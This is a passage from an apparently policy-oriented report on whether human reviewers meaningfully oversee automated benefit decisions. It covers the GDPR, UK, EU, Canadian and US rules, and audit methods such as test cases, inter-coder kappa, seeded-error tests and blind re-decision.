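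### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrows the restrictions in Article 22 to decisions based on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A public body can fully automate other significant decisions if it has a lawful basis, such as carrying out a task in the public interest. The law firm Shoosmiths expected the change to take effect in early 2026. People affected still have the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

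The Act also puts the regulators' test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, although ministers can specify which activities fall inside or outside that definition.

If the flags in Petra's office used no special category data, British law would no longer give her agency a reason to keep her there. Disability benefits would remain under the stricter rules because they depend on health data. Shoosmiths points out that the old rules gave organisations an incentive to add a person to avoid Article 22. Removing that incentive may end some token reviews. But a check before every decision, unlike a review on request, can protect people who would never complain. In Michigan, many people didn't know about the accusation in time to challenge it.

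The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, says that meaningful review should usually come after the software produces a result and must concern that result. A decision is still automated if a person only chooses or enters the input data. By this standard, an Australian aged-care assessor who enters the answers but can't change the funding level would not count as a meaningful reviewer.

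The standard also casts doubt on the British tax authority's claim that its child benefit suspensions did not involve automated decision-making because staff made them manually. Staff acted after the data match, as the ICO's guidance recommends, but they lacked the records needed to check the match.

In 2023 the ICO reported no current concerns about automated decisions on benefits and housing, largely because it found none made without human involvement. For that conclusion to be sound, the ICO needed to establish what the people involved could see and change. Shoosmiths reported in January 2026 that new draft guidance on automated decisions seemed to be late. Guidance or court rulings need to settle what a claimant gets by asking for human intervention. A person might have to decide the claim afresh, or it might be enough to check the data and run the software again. Rerunning the software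 with corrected data would help a claimant with a wrong address on file, but not one for whom the formula itself gave the wrong result.

### Duties for designers and agencies

Data protection law focuses on decisions about a person, while the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, focuses on the system. The Act sets special duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used to decide access to public benefits. It doesn't cover every automated decision. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, would hardly count as AI, although the GDPR could apply to a similar calculation in Europe.

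Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override it and stop it safely. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

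These duties could sensibly divide responsibility for Petra's position between the vendor and the agency. If the vendor supplied no way to see why the software had flagged a claim, it may have breached Article 14. If the vendor supplied one and the agency hid it to save time, the agency would have to explain how Petra had the support that Article 26 requires. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so the agency could still argue that two minutes was enough.

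None of this binds agencies yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May 2026 member states' representatives confirmed a deal to amend the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

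Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements for federal agencies on how much a decision affects people. When the likely impact is high or very high, the 2021 version, which Green quotes, requires that a person make the final decision and that people be able to intervene at specific earlier points. Petra's click might satisfy the first requirement, since she formally decides, but the second is harder to meet if she joins only at the end.

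In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the system and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to document these practices, although their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements. An agency could describe Petra as a safeguard in its documentation without stating how long she spends on a claim.

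The memorandum doesn't govern state-run systems, such as those in Arkansas and Michigan. Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building their own rules, with inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. He warns that lawmakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because that person is present. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot failures after long exposure to a system that is usually right; Petra might pass such a test in her first week but fail it after a year.

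### Who has to prove it

| Rules | When they require a person | What the person must be able to do | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decisions, unless an exception allows full automation | Change the decision competently | The organisation that controls the data |
| British law under the 2025 Act | Mainly decisions using special category data; otherwise on request | Play a meaningful part, or intervene afterwards | The organisation that controls the data |
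| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Understand, override and stop the system | The provider and the agency, for their own duties |
| Canada's directive | Decisions with a high or very high impact | Make the final decision | The federal agency |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI | Provide suitable oversight | The federal agency |

The CJEU held that under the GDPR an organisation must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, including fairness and accuracy, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that Petra failed to read the file. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. But in practice, a court or regulator will ask the agency for evidence only if somebody suspects a problem, and Petra's signature makes that less likely.

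An explanation can give the claimant a reason to ask for human intervention. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch regulator wants explanations to help people check their data and exercise their right to human intervention. If the agency told Samuel, another invented claimant, that the software had flagged him for having three addresses in a year, he could show that a flood had forced him to move.

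British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality, which they can't hand over to a supplier. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal accepted that a manufacturer might have commercial reasons for keeping details of its software secret, but held that the police still had to meet their own duty to check for bias. A benefits agency would have the same difficulty if its supplier refused to explain how its software flags cases.

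### Green's case against relying on reviewers

A legislator could require Petra's agency to give her reasons, records and more time. Green doubts this would be enough. He examined 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American risk-assessment tools for courts and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement.

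Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because an agency can add someone just to click "approve". Policies that give reviewers discretion give them more power, but Green cites research in which people often rejected software's good advice and accepted its bad advice. Policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand the system and to weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that freedom to disagree often doesn't improve decisions, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that even trained people rely too much on software.

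He also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. An agency often buys a system because it expects the system to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to notice when the system is wrong, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that these rules make bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy or fairness, it should have examined the score more closely instead of trusting judges to correct it.

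Rules that put a person at the end of the process can also shift blame onto that person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system.

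Green's first argument applies well to Petra but not to every reviewer. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, whom he acknowledges as an exception, avoided many errors when they had the original records and time to read them. His second argument applies even to reviewers who do their jobs well. If Petra caught every wrong flag, her success could still help the agency defend a system that investigates people unfairly.

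The law doesn't have to let leaders avoid responsibility in this way. The GDPR holds the organisation responsible, not Petra, and the judge in the humanities-grants case refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. But a manager can still blame a reviewer inside the agency, as Australia's aged-care department did when it attributed wrong funding levels to assessors' answers.

### Approval before use

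Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify a system before using it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification.

Petra's agency would first ask whether its use of the software was acceptable at all, since Green would ban some uses however accurate the software was. It would then consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how reliable the software is. Green would rely mainly on the software when the decision needs little judgment and the software is reliable, and would have people decide without it when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless careful tests show that the software helps them.

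If the agency wanted Petra to work with the software, it would have to test that arrangement too. Green suggests testing first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with officials, and continuing to monitor the results once the system is in use. The test would need to reproduce Petra's workload, because an official who catches most errors in an experiment with 20 claims may catch very few among 200.

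The agency would then publish its evidence. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests extending the procedure in which officials publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and respond.

Green's procedure would put the people who choose a system under scrutiny before it harms anyone, but it would not guarantee a good choice. In Arkansas, a legislative panel backed the home-care formula despite objections from people in the programme. The procedure would work better if the agency also had to publish worked examples, such as how the formula would treat an amputee, so that legislators could see what they were approving.

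It could also delay a useful system while officials kept making inconsistent decisions by hand. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige an agency to leave everything else unchanged. That is true, but the agency should judge the existing process by the same standard. If officials currently rely on hunches to choose which claims to investigate, the comparison should include their errors as well as the software's.

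### What a person can add

The strongest reason to keep a human reviewer, even one who is poor at catching software errors, is that someone has to decide whether applying a rule is fair in a particular case. Suppose an agency stops payments to anyone who misses two interviews, and Samuel missed both of his because he was with his dying mother. The record is correct and the software has applied the rule as its designers intended, but stopping his payments may still be unfair.

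Green sets out this case for human judgment before criticising the policies built on it. He cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires a person when a decision depends on ethics or context, and Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. The two positions are compatible, because someone should be able to listen to Samuel even though a person doesn't need to recalculate every speeding fine.

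Green would reply that if the software ignores something that matters, the agency should change the software or stop using it. That works for circumstances the designers can foresee. They could add an exemption for bereavement, but they would have to decide who counts as family and how long the exemption lasts. The next claimant might have missed her interviews because she was sheltering a neighbour from a violent husband. A reviewer with the power to make exceptions can deal with cases the rules don't cover.

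Other claimants have a stake in how Petra uses that power, because she may believe Samuel and doubt someone with the same story. Recording her reasons and comparing them with other reviewers' would help. But she can't do the job now, because her screen doesn't show the missed interviews or their cause, and she never speaks to Samuel.

### The humanwashing critique

Agencies often describe someone like Petra as a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this phrase makes systems sound safer than they are, much as greenwashing makes products sound better for the environment than they are.

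The metaphor of a human "in the loop" has been traced partly to remote-controlled machines. A sensor sends information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and an operator can watch this loop and intervene. A benefits system usually has no such loop. It draws data from many places and sends out a decision, but the result isn't routinely used to correct the data or the model.

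In everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" can also mean sending them information, usually without expecting them to act. Petra is in the loop in this sense because she learns which claims the software has flagged, but the agency's customers may reasonably assume that she controls the outcome.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person is helping to train the system or reviewing decisions already in use, what effect her involvement is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. They consider a person's involvement in decisions likely to be humanwashing if it has no evident effect. They add that a person may improve some tasks and worsen others, citing a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

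Their questions are more useful than their objection to the metaphor. If Petra's agency called her a "decision partner" instead, nothing would change for the people whose payments she stops. A lack of evidence doesn't prove that a reviewer has no effect, because the agency may never have measured it. But if the agency uses her presence to reassure claimants or satisfy a regulator, it ought to know how many wrong flags she catches and how many correct ones she rejects. Otherwise, it could raise her override rate by having her reject one claim in ten at random, which would make her look more independent while making her decisions worse.

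## How to audit coding and confirm that a person supervised

Suppose a national audit office sends an auditor, Ines, to Petra's agency. The agency gives her its human-review policy and a list showing that Petra or one of her two colleagues approved every stopped payment. Ines still doesn't know whether the software applies the law correctly, whether it has the right facts about each claimant, or whether Petra would notice an error in either. She needs a separate test for each, because even a careful reviewer can't correct a rule she hasn't seen.

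The agency pays 400 a month to people who look after a disabled relative for at least 35 hours a week. They may earn no more than 800 a month, after deducting what they pay someone to provide care while they work. Each month 100,000 claims come up for yearly renewal, and the software proposes to stop payment on 10,000 of them.

### Checking the code against the Act

Ines asks a lawyer to break the Act into individual requirements and a programmer to mark the lines of code that implement each one. Someone other than the programmer then writes test cases, each describing an invented claimant whose correct result is known, and Ines runs them through the software.

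| The Act | The code | Test claimant | Correct result | Software's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of no more than 800 | Earnings must be below 800 | Earns exactly 800 | Pay | Stop |
| Deduct the cost of replacement care | Subtracts the cost from earnings | Earns 900, pays 150 for care | Pay | Pay |
| At least 35 hours caring for "a disabled relative" | Counts hours for one relative only | Spends 20 hours on her mother and 15 on her father | Unclear | Stop |
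| No such requirement | Stops payment after 28 days abroad | Spent 30 days abroad | Pay | Stop |

Someone other than the programmer has to write the tests, working from the Act and not from the programmer's specification. A programmer who misread "no more than 800" as "below 800" would expect the software to reject someone earning exactly 800, and would count that rejection as a passed test.

Ines has to trace each rule in the code back to the law to find the rule about trips abroad. The same check would have revealed Colorado's question about whether applicants were "beggars". She also has to check that the code includes every requirement in the Act, in case the programmer left one out. No test can settle whether hours spent on two parents count together. The agency has to choose an interpretation and publish it so that claimants can challenge it.

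The agency should rerun every test after each change to the software or the law, and add a new one whenever a claimant wins an appeal over a rule. When Australia's parliament changed "must" to "may" in the penalty rules for job seekers, officials with a table linking the law to the code could have looked up the amended section and found the code that still cancelled payments automatically.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, a manual from the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, includes several of these steps. Auditors collect an agency's business rules, run test cases and interview its lawyers. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules in its application-sorting tools, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. A lawyer reading a rule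 may see that it has no legal basis, but is less likely to foresee what happens when two rules apply to the same person. Ines would therefore also run the test cases.

Passing every test doesn't prove the program is correct, because twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways and nobody will write a test for each. The method also suits fixed rules better than statistical models, because no Act specifies the correct risk score for a claimant. For a model, Ines can check that the same data always produce the same score and compare error rates between groups of people, as GAO recommends.

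An agency that uses a language model should keep to a fixed version, as Yorke recommends for experiments, and rerun the tests before moving to a new one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies go through a new legal procedure when an update to an AI system effectively amends the rule it applies. Test results could help decide which updates require that procedure. If a test claimant was paid under the old version but not under the new one, real claimants have good reason to want a say in the update.

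### Tracing records to documents

Ines next picks 200 claims at random and traces each entry back to its source, such as a payslip, a doctor's letter or a recorded phone call. This reveals mistyped entries. To find facts that never reached the record, she has to start with a batch of payslips and letters and check that each one is in the right file. HMRC could have tested its travel data this way, by taking families known to have come home and counting how many of their return journeys were missing.

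The most useful source may be outside the agency. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a court case, Arbuckle v Tanner, in which AI-generated transcripts appeared to carry the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the false transcript would not have shown them that the transcriber hadn't produced it. Ines might similarly ask some employers to confirm the payslips in the agency's files.

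Many entries also depend on judgment. Suppose carers can get a hardship supplement if their duties "severely limit" their chances of working, and an official codes each carer as eligible or not. A doctor's letter may be genuine and in the right file, yet two officials could read it differently. Ines therefore gives the documents for the 200 claims to two experienced coders, who work separately and see neither the agency's code nor each other's.

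| | Second coder: eligible | Second coder: not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: eligible | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First coder: not eligible | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%. But each marked only 10% of claims as eligible, so they would have agreed on most claims even if each had picked that 10% at random. The chance that both would mark a claim eligible is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both would mark it ineligible is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, or 82%.

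Cohen's kappa measures how far coders improve on chance. It is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score is poor here because, as the table shows, the coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 claimants whom at least one of them thought eligible. Whether the other 20 got the supplement would depend on which coder handled the file.

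Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each code is. If both coders had marked half the claimants eligible and still agreed on 90%, the expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.8. So Ines shouldn't apply one pass mark to every code. Reading the 20 disputed files is more useful. If most of the disputes concern carers who work part-time, the agency needs clearer guidance on what "severely limit" means for them.

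Two coders can also agree on the wrong code, for example if they learned the same mistaken rule in training, so a lawyer should check some of the files they agreed on. Once a third person has settled the disputed files, Ines can compare the results with the agency's codes.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) shows one way to keep such a check independent. Researchers had altered evidence in cases governed by written rules and recorded what the new decision should be. Three reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen pairs of original and altered cases without seeing the recorded decision or one another's answers. They then discussed their disagreements and wrote down their reasons. The recorded decision held up in 385 pairs. The reviewers accepted the labels on the original cases as correct, but Ines can't, because she is checking the agency's original codes.

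### What logs can and cannot prove

An audit trail should let Ines reconstruct a decision months later. For each claim, she needs the software version, the data as they stood on the day of the decision, the software's proposal, and a record of which documents Petra opened, how long she spent, what she decided and why. Ines also needs the letter the claimant received, because Petra's review doesn't help the claimant if she rejects a proposal but an old version of the decision goes out anyway. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version.

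Claimants also need part of this record, because they can't complain about a step they don't know took place. In the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Canadian immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says the files applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

Logs can disprove supervision more easily than they can prove it. A doctor who refuses 50 insurance claims in ten seconds can't have read them, but an official who keeps a file open for 20 minutes may not have been working on it. How long a review should take depends on the work. Another lawyer in the Canadian report cites internal figures suggesting that immigration officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. That may be enough for a simple approval but far too short for a disputed one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026),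 which proposes indicators for human review, compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. Ines could time experienced officials as they work through 30 of Petra's files. If they need eight minutes per file, Petra's two minutes and 15 seconds are not enough.

Opening a payslip doesn't prove that Petra read it, but if she never opens payslips, she can't be checking earnings. Her written reasons may help show that she reviewed a case if they mention facts specific to the claimant. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests a field where reviewers justify decisions in their own words. This is harder to fill in without thinking than a menu, although a hurried reviewer could have a language model write it.

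Logs can show that an organisation is wrong about how it makes decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence showed that they were using it to make solely automated ones.

The agency tells Ines that its reviewers override 2% of the software's proposals. This rate could mean that the software is accurate and the reviewers are alert, as the agency says, or that the reviewers approve proposals without properly checking them.

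| Among 10,000 proposals | Accurate software, perfect reviewers | Poor software, weak reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share that reviewers catch | All | One in ten |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 0 | 1,800 |

Both columns assume that reviewers never override a correct proposal. If reviewers instead overrode 200 of the poor software's proposals at random, the override rate would still be 2%, but only about 40 of the overrides would be right. A low rate can also result from instructions. EDPS (2025) reports that some local managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

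*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is fair over thousands of decisions but not over a few dozen. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that a batch of 50 proposals contains no errors. A high override rate doesn't prove good supervision either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rates.

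### Planting errors in the queue

Ines can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. For this seeded-error test, she invents 60 claimants whose payments the software wrongly proposes to stop. Experienced officials confirm that each proposal is wrong. Over several weeks, she adds the claims to the reviewers' ordinary queue, with their usual screens and workload. Reviewers know that the agency runs such tests but not which claims are fictional. The system blocks any letter or payment linked to the fictional claims.

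Petra and her colleagues catch 15 of the 60, or 25%. Another 60 claims might give a different result, so Ines calculates a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 16% to 37%. The method she uses would produce a range containing the true catch rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The result rules out a perfect catch rate and makes a rate of 10% unlikely.

She can now use the override rate to estimate how many proposals are wrong. If reviewers catch a quarter of wrong proposals and override 2% of all proposals, about 8% of proposals are wrong (2% divided by 0.25). The ends of the interval give a range of about 5 to 13%. The best estimate is that 800 of 10,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers stop 200 of these, and the other 600 cause people to wrongly lose their allowance.

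This calculation still assumes that reviewers don't override correct proposals. A reviewer who rejected every proposal would catch all 60 planted errors. So Ines also plants 60 correct proposals and counts how many the reviewers reject.

It matters even more whether the planted errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI review tools. The best tool caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also struggle to notice missing information, so some of Ines's fictional files should lack something important, such as the receipts for replacement care. Litvak doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Ines can partly address this problem by copying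 errors from appeals that claimants won, but someone noticed those errors, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

The planted claims should also come with any explanation the software normally displays. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, and were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. If Petra's agency starts showing her the reasons for each flag, it should repeat the test.

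Several proposals call for tests of this kind. Kasneci and Kasneci list the detection rate for seeded review errors as a sign of whether human oversight is real or "fictional", and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking the catch rate over time. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider. Airports already run such tests, but no benefits agency appears to have published results from one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on oversight relies mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An agency therefore has little published evidence for estimating its reviewers' catch rate and would have to measure it.

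### Deciding again without seeing the answer

Fictional claims show how reviewers respond to errors that Ines thought of. To find others, she draws 400 real claims at random from those the software flagged. Experienced officials decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the software's proposal or Petra's decision. If they conclude that the agency wrongly stopped 24 of the payments, the error rate is 6%, with an interval of about 4 to 9%. That fits the estimate of 600 in 10,000 from the planted errors. If the two results had differed widely, Ines would suspect that her planted errors were too easy or too hard to spot.

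The officials who decide the claims again can make mistakes too, so two should decide each claim separately and a third should settle any disagreement. They also need more than the two minutes Petra had, because hurried people tend to agree, and their agreement would not show that the decision was right.

Petra never sees the 90,000 claims that the software doesn't flag, so Ines also needs a sample of those. If officials would have decided 12 of 400 differently, that suggests about 2,700 mistakes a month among the unflagged claims, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. Even perfect review of the flagged claims would miss these mistakes. Some of the claimants affected no longer qualify, while others are missing a supplement they should be getting.

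*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how many jurisdictions in the American food-aid programme would reach a target for payment errors if staff reviewed only the claims flagged by AI, or if they combined this with ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review and 25 with combined review. When it flagged all of them, 21 and 27 did. So combined review with the weaker AI did better than AI-only review with the stronger one. The simulation assumes that staff successfully correct 80% of the real errors they are shown. If they correct only 60%, the numbers fall to 17 and 24. A state could replace this assumption with a measured rate by running a seeded-error test.

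Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has tried parts of this method. It sends a percentage of the visitor-visa applications selected for automatic approval to officers for full review instead, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a similar check on work permits, in which staff monitor whether officers approve the same applicants as the software. But officers ordinarily receive a spreadsheet showing how the software sorted each application, and the department trains them not to be influenced by it. For the quality check, it would be safer to hide the software's sorting from officers.

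The Canadian software can only approve eligibility or pass an application to an officer, so checking its approvals won't show whether its sorting affects refusals. The lawyer who cited the two-minute figure believes officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it is marked high-risk. IRCC could test this by having officers decide a sample of those files again with the mark hidden.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to find fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a control group, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. DWP compared staff decisions on the two groups and found that in 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. This is useful evidence, but most flags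 could still be wrong. If staff found fraud in 5% of the control group, they would find it in only 15% of the flagged requests. The comparison also depends on staff not knowing which requests the model flagged, since they might check those more closely.

Blind re-decision can't replace Petra's own review. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance says that people must be meaningfully involved in every decision and that occasional spot checks aren't enough. Ines's sample shows how well reviewers are doing, but it helps only the claimants in it unless the agency looks for others with the same problem.

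### Cost, gaming and staff surveillance

These tests take skilled people away from other work. If two officials each spend half an hour on each of 800 claims, re-decision takes 800 hours. Having two people each code 200 claims, at 20 minutes per claim, takes another 133 hours, and preparing 120 fictional claims might take 120. At 40 an hour, the staff time costs about 42,000. That is less than a fifth of the 240,000 that the 600 people who wrongly lost their allowance lose between them for every month it stays stopped, but an agency that looks only at its own budget might count the 240,000 as a saving.

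The cost of auditing is a stronger objection for smaller schemes. DWP's model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected after review, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. That is roughly £700 a request, and a large annual audit could use up much of the saving. A department can test less often when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. But if a scheme saves money only when nobody checks it, the department should reconsider the scheme. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but needs 15 minutes of checking by an experienced employee. Such a tool might still be worth having, but managers should include the checking time when they assess it.

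People will also try to do well on the tests. A vendor who knows the test cases can make the software pass them without improving how it handles other cases, so Ines should keep some secret and change them regularly. Reviewers may learn to recognise fictional claimants, for instance by their lack of history with the agency, and warn one another. A manager may cut workloads during the test and raise them afterwards. Planting a few errors every week makes this harder than planting all 60 in one month.

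Petra may object that the log showing whether she had time to read a file also shows her manager every pause. If he uses it to rank staff by speed, the audit will make review worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, where managers measure throughput, overriding the software not harm a reviewer's career, and that training include cases known to be wrong. Results from a seeded-error test are therefore better used for training than for discipline.

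Individual catch rates are also too imprecise to compare. If Petra saw 20 of the 60 planted errors and caught five, the interval for her catch rate would run from about 11% to 47%. A colleague who caught eight might be no better. Ines can report on the team as a whole and let Petra see which errors she missed. But the agency can't make the logs completely anonymous. In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to be able to re-examine decisions if one reviewer has gone badly wrong, which requires a record of who decided what. Limiting access to a few auditors, under rules agreed with staff, is a reasonable compromise.

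Blind re-decision also means that more people read claimants' medical letters. Seeded claims avoid this because they involve no real claimant. For real claims, the agency can hide names and keep the documents on its own system. Hiding more may defeat the purpose, because an official can't judge whether someone provides 35 hours of care without reading about the person who needs it.

### When the rules are secret

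IRCC keeps its sorting rules internal to prevent fraud. This is reasonable, because a dishonest applicant who knew exactly what made an application "routine" could write one to match. The argument is much weaker for rules that decide legal entitlement. The 800 limit in Petra's agency comes from an Act that anyone can read, and claimants need to know how the software applies it.

Auditors can examine information even when there is good reason to keep it from the public. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living there, looked into concerns that DWP's model might use nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. DWP agreed to discuss classified information with IMA staff, but IMA (2026) could not publish the details. This is better than no scrutiny, though claimants have to trust the IMA's judgment. DWP could give claimants more evidence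 by publishing error rates for different nationalities, which would not reveal how the model selects people.

A vendor may refuse to show its code because competitors could copy it. Ines can still enter her test claimants and check the results, which would be enough to find the mistake about earning exactly 800. She might miss the rule about trips abroad, because she would have to think of testing for it. Kasneci and Kasneci note that access to inputs and outputs alone may not be enough for a rigorous audit. The agency should negotiate fuller access before it signs the contract. FedScoop reports that under GAO's framework, setting requirements, documentation and evaluation are the government's job, even when it buys the AI from a company.

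### What public auditors check now

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have jointly written a guide to auditing machine learning. It includes a catalogue of audit steps, which Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes as the first to be internationally agreed. The separate Dutch framework also covers simple rule-based systems, according to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. When the British auditors introduced the joint guide in NAO's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, they said they were not seeing many examples of machine learning in decision-making. Auditors now have far more to examine. Caputo cites an official inventory of 3,611 AI uses in American federal agencies, 445 of them classed as high-impact.

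Under GAO's manual, auditors check human supervision by collecting an agency's procedures, workload assessments and test plans, and by interviewing developers, designers, managers and test users. At Petra's agency, these steps would probably reveal that she has too little time and can't see why a case was flagged. They would not show how many errors she misses, because they don't include planting errors or deciding cases again. The ICO's toolkit goes further by calling for a documented sample size, a target accuracy rate and a log of overrides with reasons.

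Caputo proposes encouraging agencies to do more by having courts defer to those that have audited their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Each agency would also keep a dossier on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. This could save judges from examining the same software in thousands of cases, but its value depends on what the standards require. If an agency could meet them with a policy, a training record and a list of Petra's approvals, a claimant who had wrongly lost her allowance would find it harder to win in court. Requiring a measured catch rate and a blind sample of decisions would give the judge a much better reason to defer.
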